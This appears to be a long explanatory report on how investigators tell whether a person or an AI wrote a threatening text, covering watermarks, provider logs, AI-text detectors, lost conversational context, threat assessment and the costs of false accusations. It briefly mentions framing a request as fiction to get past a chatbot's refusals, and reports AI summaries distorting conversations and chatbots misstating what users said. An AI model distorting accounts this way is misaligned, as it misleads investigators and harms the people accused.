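A false positive in a watermark test means that the detector reports a mark in text that has none. In a school, that could lead to a wrongful accusation of cheating with AI. In a threat investigation, it could clear someone who wrote the threat, while a missed mark could leave an innocent person under suspicion. A threshold that suits a school may therefore be wrong for the police. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes a method that lets the tester set separate limits for the two errors. The choice of detector also matters. *TextSeal* (2026) criticizes one of SynthID's trained detectors for offering no guaranteed false positive rate and for getting much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

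A mark also can't separate writing from heavy editing. News reports in August 2026 warned that Claude would mark text it had only proofread. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves so few of Claude's words that the mark may not be detectable, whereas a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout. Both can be right, depending on the text's length and how much Claude changed. According to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody knows how often the deployed detectors flag text that a person wrote and a model edited. For the tenant whose complaint a chatbot made firmer, a mark would show that the chatbot was involved, but not that it supplied the word "regret".

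#### Who can run the test

Each company that watermarks text uses its own key, so an investigator has to test for each company separately. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's detector is in private preview for eligible organizations. Its examples include law enforcement, the media and independent researchers, but not people accused of crimes or their lawyers. OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organizations access to its detector. Google told developers on its forum that no public tool checks text from its hosted Gemini models.

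Police could therefore test a text against Claude's key, but the suspect could not, and a suspect who disputed the result would have to rely on the company that produced it. Nemecek and colleagues want published error rates and a way to contest results that doesn't depend on the vendor alone. Most companies could supply the error rates at little expense.

Many machine-written texts have no mark. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU, but not elsewhere by default, so a monologue that ChatGPT wrote for a playwright in the US would probably be unmarked. Anthropic marks text worldwide and has been adding the feature to older models, but text those models wrote before then is still unmarked.

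### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed note inside a file. When Claude makes an image file, for example, it attaches a note recording that Claude made or processed it. Anthropic signs the note with a private key, and the signature covers a digital fingerprint of the file's contents. Anyone can check that Anthropic issued the note and that the file has not changed since. Camera makers and photo-editing software also use the format, an open standard called C2PA. Anthropic offers a free checker, and OpenAI has a public page for checking images and audio.

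Forging a credential would require the company's private key, so a valid credential is strong evidence about the file. But credentials are easily lost, and Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. There seems to be no published rate of loss, and such a rate would mostly reflect how people handle their files.

The note doesn't help with ordinary text, because copying a paragraph copies only the characters and not anything attached to the file. A chat reply usually isn't a file to begin with, so the playwright's monologue never had a credential.

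Credentials are more useful against fake screenshots, such as the AI-altered Instagram post that a Florida girl sent to a school. If the editing tool had attached a credential and she had sent the original file, a check would have taken seconds. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* recommends combining credentials with watermarks where possible, because credentials give more context and watermarks may survive more changes.

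### Provider logs

An AI company's log of a conversation is the best evidence of the four. It contains the exact reply, the request that led to it, the time and the account. If the four sentences in the playwright's notes match a stored reply word for word, coincidence isn't a serious possibility, even if the sentences are short. The comparison needs no threshold and has no false positive rate to dispute.

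Whoever makes the comparison still has to read the conversation in order. If a man types a threat and asks the chatbot to fix the spelling, the corrected threat appears in an assistant turn. Someone who searched only the assistant turns would conclude that the machine had written it, even though the man's draft is in the user turn just above.

The log also shows which account made the request, but not who was using it. If a person uses a chatbot through another company's app, the AI company's record may identify only the app. The log ends when the text leaves the service, so unlike the editor that Dycke and colleagues built, it can't show what a writer did with a chatbot's paragraph afterward.

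Chat records can also be deleted or hard to obtain. The playwright could probably show an officer the request in his chat history within a minute, if anyone asked him before he cleared it. A copy from the company would be better evidence than his own screenshot, but police would normally need a warrant for it, and the company can't supply what it has deleted. If a model runs on someone's own computer, there is no company log. The program may save a history, but the computer's owner can edit it.

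An investigator who has only the text must also work out which company to ask, and software can help. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 AI models to other AI models and asked which lab was responsible. The two best named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other labs. They usually mistook the writing of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude's.

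In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to tell five model families apart. It was right 99.7% of the time on familiar material and 74% of the time when both the kind of text and the model version were new. Such guesses are useful as leads, but a wrong one could mislead an investigator. If the system attributed a text written by Kimi to Anthropic's model, the investigator could ask Anthropic, correctly learn that it had no record of the text, and might then wrongly conclude that the suspect had lied about using a chatbot.

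### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector has no key or log to check, so it relies on the wording. Some detectors are classifiers trained on human and machine texts, and others measure how predictable the words are to a language model. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Critics of this approach still cite the withdrawal, but detectors have improved a great deal since then.

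The best recent results come from Desai and colleagues, who tested detectors on 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of them, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. One of the researchers works for Pangram, and documents in the collection averaged 751 words, but error rates this close to zero make it hard to argue that detectors don't work.

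Detectors can also score high because the test is easy. The best detector in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska, 2026) labeled up to 99.6% of tokens correctly on text from 21 language models, but its training data came from the same collection. An investigator can't train a detector on text from the suspect's chatbot.

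#### Mixed and short texts

Detectors can misclassify texts that a person and a machine wrote together. Dycke and colleagues ran ten detectors on the texts whose writing they had recorded keystroke by keystroke. When texts were counted as human if AI had produced less than half of them, the two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, had false positive rates of 11.5% and 15.5%. Seven of the eight open detectors flagged between 96% and 100% of the human texts, and the eighth flagged 60%.

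The gap between 15.5% and zero comes partly from definitions. Dycke and colleagues counted any verdict other than "human" as a flag, including "mixed", so a detector that correctly detected a few AI sentences in someone's essay was recorded as giving a false positive. This doesn't fully explain the open detectors' results, since a rate of 100% must include essays that people wrote with no AI help. For the commercial detectors, the two results are compatible. They rarely flag a long, wholly human text, but their verdict is hard to use on a text written jointly by a person and an AI, such as the tenant's email to his landlord.

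Detectors also have no access to the prompt. Dycke and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify AI sentences that came from more than a request to polish the language. The two commercial products did worst, with F1 scores of about 0.25.

Some detectors are also less reliable on short texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the detector RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word texts by people, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, kept its false positive rate at 1% but caught only 32% of machine texts at that length, down from 72%. A third was stable at every length. The result for a text as short as the playwright's monologue would therefore depend largely on which detector the investigator used.

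#### Whose writing looks like a machine's?

Detectors make more errors on some groups of writers than on others. Earlier research found that several detectors were more likely to flag writing by people using English as a second language. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for a similar effect in 59,947 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar personal stories. The detector they used flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for differences such as length, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the likely autistic group. When the researchers cut 33,216 of the longer posts to 300 words, the odds were 50% higher for that group.

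The difference is real but small, about four extra flags per thousand posts. The study used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2, a model several generations out of date, and the researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted. It therefore provides little evidence about how today's products treat autistic writers. The researchers also couldn't fully explain the difference. Detectors tend to flag predictable writing, but the likely autistic group's posts were, if anything, slightly less predictable.

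In a threat case, this bias could lead police to suspect the person who asked for help. Suppose an autistic woman shows the police threatening messages and her own written account of them. If a detector labels her account as machine-written, an officer who knows that people now fake evidence with AI may suspect her of inventing the whole thing.

Similar accusations already occur outside policing. In May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for that. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These are self-reports,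 and some may be false.

#### Naming a person from one text

The same models can often name a human author without searching the web or seeing a list of suspects. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and it named the reviewer of 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The models appear to recognize people whose writing they saw in training. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers it said it didn't know, it named none of the writers.

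Asking a model to name the author will tempt anyone who has an anonymous threat and no suspect. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time and named the wrong person about one time in eight. Many of the writers in the collections tested were prolific. Most people who come to the attention of the police have published very little, so the true author often won't be among the names the model can recognize. The study's prompt told models to give their best answer even when unsure, and a detective's question could easily have the same effect. The model might then name a well-known blogger who writes a bit like the culprit.

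A forger could also have a chatbot imitate someone's style. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews research suggesting that AI models still struggle to copy ordinary writers from a few samples, though newer models come closer. If imitations become good enough, a tool that identifies authors by style will attribute the forged text to the person imitated.

US federal courts would probably test such evidence under the Daubert standard, whose criteria include whether a technique has a known error rate. Error rates for AI-text detectors range from zero for one commercial product on long human texts to about 100% for several open detectors on the wholly or mostly human texts that Dycke and colleagues collected, so a single overall figure would be of little use to a judge. A court would need the rate for texts of similar length and style by similar writers, and that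 rate will seldom exist for a threatening message.

### What the labeling laws cover

The main EU rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) counts four duties in it. The most relevant one here requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. Exceptions cover very short text (Information Age, *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*) and proofreading (Stan, 2026, *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*).

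This duty can cover private text, because the company marks the words as the model produces them and doesn't know where they will be used. The duty on the person who uses the text is much narrower. It generally covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that it no longer applies after genuine human review. The playwright would not have to label a speech in his notes.

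China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since September 1, 2025. Services that chat or write like a person must show a visible notice in or near the text and put hidden information in the metadata of generated files. Users must declare AI-made content when they publish it on a platform, but not when they keep it to themselves. Users can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months. That log might help an innocent person more than the label would.

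California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in plain text. None of the three laws requires a company that flags a text to check it for a mark before sending it to the police.

### When someone says "the AI wrote it"

Conclusive technical evidence that ChatGPT wrote the monologue would correct a mistake about who wrote it but not a mistake about what it meant, because a watermark is equally likely whether the playwright wanted a villain's speech or an announcement of a real attack. If he sent the text to the mayor, it would hardly matter whether he or ChatGPT had written it.

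Better detectors could make the playwright look worse. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge whether a text's ideas, as distinct from its prose, came from a person. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time. The playwright came up with the villain, the town hall and election night himself, so a correct verdict would be "human ideas, AI prose". An officer who didn't know about the play could easily take that to mean a real plan that he had AI write up.

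The opposite problem is a guilty person who falsely claims that AI wrote a text. Every real case of false attribution makes that excuse more believable, and some people will be tempted to use it because a missing watermark doesn't disprove it. Suppose 100 suspects each say that a chatbot wrote a threatening text, and 20 are telling the truth. If a watermark test catches 80% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, it will flag the texts of 16 honest suspects and about one liar. It will find no watermark in the other 83 or so texts, four of which will come from honest suspects.

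If the texts have been edited and the test detects the watermark in only 17% of them, about 17 of the 20 honest suspects will have no detectable mark. Police who treat a missing mark as proof of a lie will be wrong about those 17. The number would be higher if some of the honest suspects used a service that doesn't watermark its text.

Style is no longer a reliable rebuttal to the claim that a machine wrote a text either. Forensic linguists have long assumed that each person writes in a fairly stable and distinctive way, and combinations of ordinary phrases helped connect the Unabomber's manifesto to its author. Mikros argues that it is increasingly hard to assume that one person wrote a document without a machine's help. A prosecutor who says that a threat sounds like the defendant now has to address the possibility that software imitated the defendant, or that the defendant routinely writes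 with software.

The most practical response is to ask which service and account the suspect used, roughly when, and what they typed, because someone can check these details. An honest user of a logged service can often answer, and the company can confirm the answers from its records, which would contradict an invented conversation. But a suspect who can't produce a chat from nine months ago may have deleted it, and one who ran a model at home may never have had a company log. In those cases the failure to produce a chat is weak evidence, and investigators should look for other records from the time.

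## What can the surrounding context show about who wrote a text and what it meant?

A watermark or a company's log can show that a chatbot wrote the playwright's monologue, but only the surrounding messages show that he wanted it for a play. Those messages are easy to lose before the text reaches the person who decides what to do about him.

### How a harmless chat turns into a plan

In a fuller version of the hypothetical chat, the playwright first outlines a comedy for his amateur company about a sacked clerk who wants revenge on the council. The chatbot suggests giving the clerk a speech. "Write it in the first person, with a time and a place," he answers. The chatbot writes four sentences in which the speaker promises to enter the town hall by the side door on election night and burn it down. The playwright replies, "Perfect. I'll do it on the 14th," meaning the first rehearsal.

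Anyone who reads all five messages will see a man working on a comedy. The table follows the chat through four ordinary processing steps.

| Illustrative step | What remains | What a reader would probably think |
|---|---|---|
| The export drops the turn labels | All five messages, run together | He is writing a comedy, but the remark about the 14th is odd |
| The case system keeps only the flagged passage and the messages beside it | The instruction, the threat and the reply | He had someone write a threat for him and approved it |
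| A length limit cuts off the start | The threat and the reply | He announced an arson and set a date |
| Software writes a summary for the file | "User plans to burn down the town hall on election night and confirms the date" | He has a plan |

The file contains nothing false until the last step. Losing the labels makes an author error possible, because the threat and the reply now seem to come from the same "I". Once the outline of the comedy is gone, even a reader who guesses that a chatbot wrote the threat will probably make a meaning error. The summary adds a fact error and hides a clue, because a careful reader of the third version might have noticed that election night and the 14th could be different days.

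Each step has a sensible purpose. Plain text is easier to search, a summary saves an officer time, and an excerpt keeps a stranger from reading the rest of the playwright's chat.

AI summaries of conversations contain errors often enough to matter. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model summarize 192 conversations between people and an assistant, and trained annotators checked the results. They found that 70.3% of the summaries contained at least one invention or distortion, a category that includes putting two messages in the wrong order. They also found that 29.7% left out a whole message, usually from the middle of the conversation, and 20.8% presented something a speaker had said as a fact. Many summaries had more than one fault. In a police file, presenting a speaker's claim as a fact could turn "he said he had a rifle" into "he has a rifle". The model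 dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Turn labels

Turn labels can correct a mistake about who wrote a text, because they show which words the user sent. They mislead when someone pastes a chatbot's text into a user turn, or asks the chatbot to correct a threat he wrote himself.

Language models can also misattribute words in a conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models with pairs of words, where the model either copied the second word from the user or made one up. When asked immediately where the word had come from, the models recognized all of their own. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they recognized only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's.

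Without feedback on their answers, the models did worse on their own words, at 38%, and better on the user's, at 76%. With only two answers to choose from, they were attributing most of their own words to the user. An investigator who asked such a model what a suspect had said could be given the chatbot's words as the suspect's. These were small tests with single words, and stronger models are now available. But an ordinary program can sort a log by its labels without such mistakes, so there is little reason to rely on a model's memory for this.

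Using one model to check another's work helps only partly. When Ramnath and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find summaries that had mixed up the speakers, the models' balanced accuracy was 71% and 73%, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

A wrong label can also change how software judges the text itself. In one set of tests in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a model pointed out an error about 17% of the time when the text appeared as its own earlier message, and 70% of the time when the same text appeared as a stored memory.

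### The request that led to the text

The request given to the AI is the most direct evidence for correcting a misreading of what a text meant. If a playwright asked for a villain's speech before anyone suspected him, that request is much stronger evidence than the same explanation given after the police arrive.

The surrounding context can mislead because anyone can present a request as fiction. A man who wants a real manifesto might ask a chatbot for a villain's speech to get past its refusals, and his chat log would look much like a playwright's.

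The scanner in the earlier illustration flagged 80 dangerous people and, because of machine-written text, about 10,000 harmless ones. If 90% of those harmless people had asked for fiction, and eight of the dangerous ones had disguised their request as fiction, clearing everyone who asked for a story would spare about 9,000 innocent people and miss eight dangerous ones. So a request for fiction makes innocence far more likely, but a reviewer shouldn't close a case for that reason alone if something outside the chat, such as a threat to a neighbor, points to a real plan.

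### The rest of the conversation

Reading the messages before and after a text can correct mistakes about what it meant, and sometimes about who wrote it. The best experiments on this concern abusive comments, so they apply to threats only by analogy.

In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of people judged 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages without context, and another group also saw the preceding comment. The verdict changed for 13 comments (5.2%), nine of which went from harmless to toxic. In most later, larger tests, context made people less likely to judge a text as toxic or abusive. In an experiment with 8,000 tweets in *Graphically Speaking* (2025), the share that people called abusive fell from 18% to 10% once they could read the thread.

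The largest proportional drop is in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which compares two sets of ratings for 9,903 replies to news comments. Raters who saw only the reply called 7.2% of them toxic, while raters who also saw the comment it answered called 1.2% toxic. The ratings made with context come from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), which reports that context usually didn't change the score, and that when it did, it usually lowered it.

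If context affected threats the way it affected these replies, it would remove about five out of six alarms, but nobody seems to have tested that. The Wikipedia result shows that context can also make a mild sentence look worse. The playwright's "I'll do it on the 14th" is harmless after a comedy outline but alarming after a threat.

Giving reviewers more to read doesn't always help. When the researchers in the Wikipedia study showed people several earlier comments, people tended to ignore them all. The researchers got better results when they showed one comment and asked a question about it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on the children's gaming platform, used blocks of 50 lines because the same message can be friendly in one conversation and part of grooming in another.

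Readers can reasonably disagree about what a text means even when they have its full context. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages judge just under 3,000 Reddit comments in their original threads. When the annotators disagreed, both readings were often defensible.

#### When software reads the conversation

Software often benefits from context as well. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) found that four types of classifier judged abusive replies substantially better when they also had information about the tweet being answered.

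A language model can misread a conversation even when it has the full text. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, treated the word "you" as a sign of hostility. Among comments that people considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without the word and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

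People say "you" more often deep in an argument, which led Haiku to raise more false alarms there. Showing it the comment being answered made this bias slightly worse. The bias did not appear in the chatbot dialogues that Yue and Vance tested, so it matters less for an AI company's logs than for messages between people. The tenant's complaint to his landlord, which a chatbot had made firmer, is one such message and would use "you" often.

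A model's earlier verdicts on other cases may also influence its verdict on a new one. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models to judge forum comments, computer code and meals, either one at a time or after a run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation. When the earlier answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no", the next verdict shifted in the same direction by about five percentage points. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50, and items on which the model was already unsure shifted about twice as much. The effect on forum comments was small and less certain than the effect on code. A company can easily avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each person, so that guilty verdicts on other people can't count against the playwright.

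Finally, the chatbot's replies can misstate what the user said. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) quotes a conversation in which Bensen wrote that he would rebuild part of a project later. The chatbot agreed enthusiastically, then included postponing the work in a list of things to avoid. In 40 test sessions with models from ten families, no model noticed the reversal without prompting. The examples are few and come from Bensen's own chats, but the problem will be familiar to many chatbot users. Investigators should take a user's views from the user's own messages.

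### Editing history and login records

A document's editing history can correct a mistake about who wrote a text. If four sentences appeared in the playwright's notes in one second, he pasted them. But he could have pasted his own words from another file, and a person can also retype a chatbot's text. The history also preserves deleted sentences, which a hostile reader could use against a writer who had changed their mind.

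If no history survives, style may help a little. Mikros cites research in which language models, without special training, detected subtle style changes within a document better than older methods did. Such changes could suggest where a pasted passage begins, but not its source.

Device and login records are the best protection against identity error, in which someone else has faked a message or used an account. A record showing that the playwright's account was inactive on the day of a threat would count strongly in his favor. When the records match, they show that his account or phone sent the text, but not that he did. His son might have used the phone, or an AI agent might have acted while the playwright was asleep.

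Shared devices make it harder to tell from context who wrote a text. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, describes systems in homes, care settings and cars that linked one person's history to somebody else. Voice assistants could also mistake a nearby speaker for their main user.

Names identify a person even less reliably than logins. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested a single AI memory that held facts from ten conversations between different people. When the question was about a person who shared a name with someone else, 54% of the prompts the software assembled for the model contained a fact from another person's conversation. Companies normally keep each customer's memory separate, so this should be rare in a consumer chatbot. A police database that an officer searches by name is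 more like the test, and a mix-up there would put a stranger's threat in the playwright's file.

### What the person has done

A person's behavior outside the text is weak evidence of who wrote it but the strongest evidence of what it meant. Schools and police assess that meaning through behavioral threat assessment, in which a team, usually including school staff, mental health specialists and police, judges whether someone who has made a threat is moving toward carrying it out. *School Safety Concerns and Solutions* reports that 82% of US public schools had such a team or something similar in the 2022–23 school year.

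NCITE's *A directory of threat assessment models* (2024) describes separate models for schools and universities. Teams using any of the main US school models are supposed to define what makes a threat serious, according to the Learning Policy Institute.

The University of Nebraska Public Policy Center's *Review of Recent Trends in Behavioral Threat Assessment* (2025) lists three core factors for assessors to consider: how much energy a person is putting into a grievance or plan, why the grievance matters so much to that person, and how the person regards a particular target. The review advises assessors to look beyond a single communication. They also look for steps toward an attack, such as getting a weapon or studying the building. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* draws on a database of prevented attacks and recommends looking for these warning behaviors as early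 as possible.

This approach relies partly on a 2002 US government study of school attacks, which the National Academies' *K-12 Behavioral Threat Assessment Efficacy and Implementation Evaluation Research* (2024) summarizes. The study found that attackers rarely acted on a sudden impulse and fitted no useful profile. In more than four out of five cases, at least one other person knew about the plan, so talking to friends and relatives can reveal more than reading more messages.

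By these standards the playwright looks harmless. He spent one evening on the monologue, has no quarrel with the council, and hasn't bought any petrol. But he may have photographed the town hall's side door for the set designer, and someone who had read only the monologue would take the photograph as preparation for an attack.

AI weakens two of these indicators. A detailed 20-page plan used to suggest determination, because a person had to work it out. A chatbot can now write one in a minute, so a document's length is much weaker evidence of its owner's determination. Purchases also used to require a person's decision, but an AI agent can now make them, as with the farmer's sacks of stump remover. Assessors should therefore check which actions the person took and which an AI took in the person's name.

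#### How well tested is threat assessment?

Research on threat assessment is extensive but mostly weak. The National Academies' workshop discussed a review of 32 school studies. Half had no comparison group and looked at a single point in time, and only two included features such as randomly assigning schools to use the method. More than half took place in Virginia, and more than half examined one model, the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, or its predecessor. Another review, cited in *Holding collaboration together*, found that 18 of 23 articles were about these two models. The University of Virginia (2022), where researchers developed the model, counted 39 publications on school threat assessment and classed 18% as controlled studies.

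Dewey Cornell, who led that work, told the workshop that schools using the model had resolved thousands of threats, with no shootings and no serious injuries in 99% of cases. In a Florida study, about 80% of threats were easy to resolve, and fewer than 1% of the students were arrested. Cornell acknowledged that these results can't prove the model prevents shootings, because shootings are too rare. The 99% figure is also weak evidence, since nearly all threats are never carried out.

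The results on punishment are more relevant to false accusations. Schools that use threat assessment suspend fewer pupils, and in one study staff became much less supportive of automatic punishment after training. Both results suggest that the method encourages people to ask what a pupil meant. But the researchers mostly measured how schools responded, not how often teams correctly judged a threat to be serious. Teams tend to rate threats that mention a weapon as more serious, so they would probably do the same with a chatbot's story about a pupil with a knife.

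There is even less evidence for adults. The tools that police and probation services use to assess violent extremism are newer, and researchers have not yet shown that these tools are accurate enough.

### Does more context mean more surveillance?

To establish that the playwright is harmless, someone has to look into his private life by reading his chats, checking when he logged in and perhaps talking to his neighbors. Nearly everyone scanners flag has done nothing wrong, so innocent people would bear nearly all of this intrusion.

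The usual reply is that reviewers could open the context only after a flag, and keep it only if the case goes forward. Waiting for a flag works well where the records already exist. An AI company stores its users' chats anyway, so letting a reviewer read more of them doesn't add to what it collects. But a school that wants to check how pupils wrote their essays has to record everyone's drafts beforehand, so the rule limits who reads the drafts but not how many are recorded.

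A flag alone is also weak grounds for opening someone's chats. In the illustration, the scanner flagged 20,080 accounts, of which 80 belonged to dangerous people, so the rule would expose the chats of 20,000 innocent people and whatever those chats contain about their families and friends. Opening the records in stages would reduce the harm. A reviewer would first read the conversation that contains the flagged text, which would probably be enough to clear most fiction writers, and would turn to login records and interviews only if that conversation left real doubt.

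More records can also create new suspicions. Someone who reads a year of the playwright's chats to find out whether he was writing a comedy may come across a question about fire doors and an angry remark about his council tax. At the National Academies' workshop, Meghan Whittaker of the US Department of Education said that threat assessments often treat poor attendance, past behavior problems and bullying as indicators, and all of these are more common among disabled children. Reviewers should therefore have to write down what they want to learn before they open any records, and stop once they have learned it.

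The second half of the reply has a more serious flaw, because if the company deletes the chat after clearing the playwright, a fusion center's copy of the four sentences could outlast the evidence in his favor. Deleting context protects him only if every copy of the flag is deleted too. Otherwise, the company should send his request for a villain's speech with the threat and tell every recipient to keep the two together. This adds one sentence to the file and reveals only that he writes plays.

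Asking the person under suspicion is often the least intrusive way to get context. If the playwright opened the chat on his own phone, nobody would need to search the rest of his account. This won't work if asking would warn a dangerous person, who could then hide evidence or act sooner.

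## What do false accusations cost, and can they be undone?

If an officer asked, the playwright could clear himself in a minute by opening the chat on his phone, but that wouldn't undo whatever harm the accusation had already done. The harm begins before anyone flags him, because people who know that software reads their notes may write differently. It can also continue long after an officer has apologized.

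In every known referral by an AI company, the user, not the AI, typed the suspicious words, so most evidence about these costs comes from people whom police suspected for other reasons. Several of the worst cases began with errors in face recognition or gun detection. These cases are only analogies, because they show how officers respond to a mistaken alert but not how often text produces one.

### Being watched

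A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or searches because someone may be watching. After leaks in June 2013 revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, views of 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell, and a study of 41 countries found fewer Google searches for sensitive terms. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this early evidence. Both findings come from comparing behavior before and after the leaks, so other changes that summer could have contributed.

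Over six weeks in autumn 2023, Festic and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users. Participants received up to 19 prompts, each with a news story on a sensitive subject and a 70% chance that the story mentioned data tracking. For example, one plain story covered new abortion bans in the US, while the tracking version covered women who deleted their period-tracking apps because of the bans. After a tracking story, people were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject than after a plain one, on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information were 13% lower, and the odds that they would disclose something personal were 23% lower.

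These effects are small, and it isn't clear that feeling watched caused them. The tracking stories raised that feeling by only about 0.04 points, on a scale where people already averaged 3.7 out of 5. Readers may have reacted instead to what happened to the people in the stories. Participants who saw more tracking stories over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable overall, though this was a weak test because most people saw around 13.

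*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey that asked 5,025 people in Kazakhstan political questions. Reminding them that the government could see their online activity cut answers to the sensitive questions by about three percentage points. Telling them that encryption protected their answers made no difference. Kazakhstan represses journalists and dissidents, so the size of the effect won't carry over to chatbot users in a democracy. The failed reassurance may be the more useful result, since AI companies will be tempted to reassure users who worry about police referrals.

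So far, chatbot users seem to confide a great deal. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, nearly a fifth of whom had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, according to Psychiatric News. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo promotes itself on privacy, and according to PPC Land (2026), the company ran the survey of 1,944 US adults itself and didn't weight the results.

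People confide in chatbots even though they expect little privacy. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT. Although 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Each person also judged 30 invented cases in which someone shared their chats. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made sharing more acceptable. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference, even though the recipients included a government agency and the purposes included fighting terrorism. A police referral comes without consent and with the user's name attached, so it meets none of the three conditions that made sharing more acceptable. The respondents might judge a referral differently if the chat contained a threat.

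In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people from states with and without abortion bans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the risk of government surveillance in return for useful answers, but became wary when the subject was abortion. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but the interviews suggest that people hold back when they can imagine being prosecuted. News of arrests over chats may lead more people to imagine it.

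All these surveys predate the September 2026 arrest of the Florida woman who used Claude as a diary. A before-and-after count of sensitive chats, like the Wikipedia study, could show whether the news changed how people use chatbots, but only the AI companies have the data. Jonathon Penney, who did the Wikipedia study, discusses his book on chilling effects with Hendrix (2026) in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*. He sees chilling effects as pressure to conform as well as silence. A count of chats would therefore miss some of the effect, such as a playwright who kept using the chatbot but gave his villain a tamer speech.

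### Losing an account

Only about 3.5% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 led to an appeal, and about one appeal in nine succeeded. Many of the users who didn't appeal were probably spammers who knew they had broken the rules. But if wrongful bans were a tenth as common among them as among the people who appealed, another 116,000 users lost accounts by mistake. This figure is only illustrative, and it covers every kind of violation, not just threats.

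Losing access to a chatbot is usually a nuisance. Losing an account that holds someone's email, phone number and photographs does far more damage, as it did to the San Francisco father whom Google wrongly reported. Losing a bank account may be worse still, because it is hard to receive wages or pay rent without one. There seems to be no public count of customers whom banks drop after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), and customers can't provide one because banks aren't allowed to tell them about the reports.

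### Visits, arrests and jail

Five men in California sued the US government in 2014 after police suspicious activity reports about them entered counterterrorism databases. By their account, Courthouse News reports, police had questioned some of them, and the behavior deemed suspicious included practicing their religion, buying computers at Best Buy and waiting for a mother at a train station. Police charged none of them. A government lawyer told the appeal judges that an innocent piece of information could turn out to be the "missing piece" of a puzzle. Almost any fact about anyone could, so this argument doesn't help an officer decide which facts to leave out.

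An alert can also bring armed officers within minutes. Police forced the Maryland student to his knees after a camera system flagged his bag of chips as a gun while he sat outside his school following football practice. A reviewer normally checks flagged text first, which takes longer, but the extra time doesn't always help. The Tennessee schoolgirl was still arrested over a joke.

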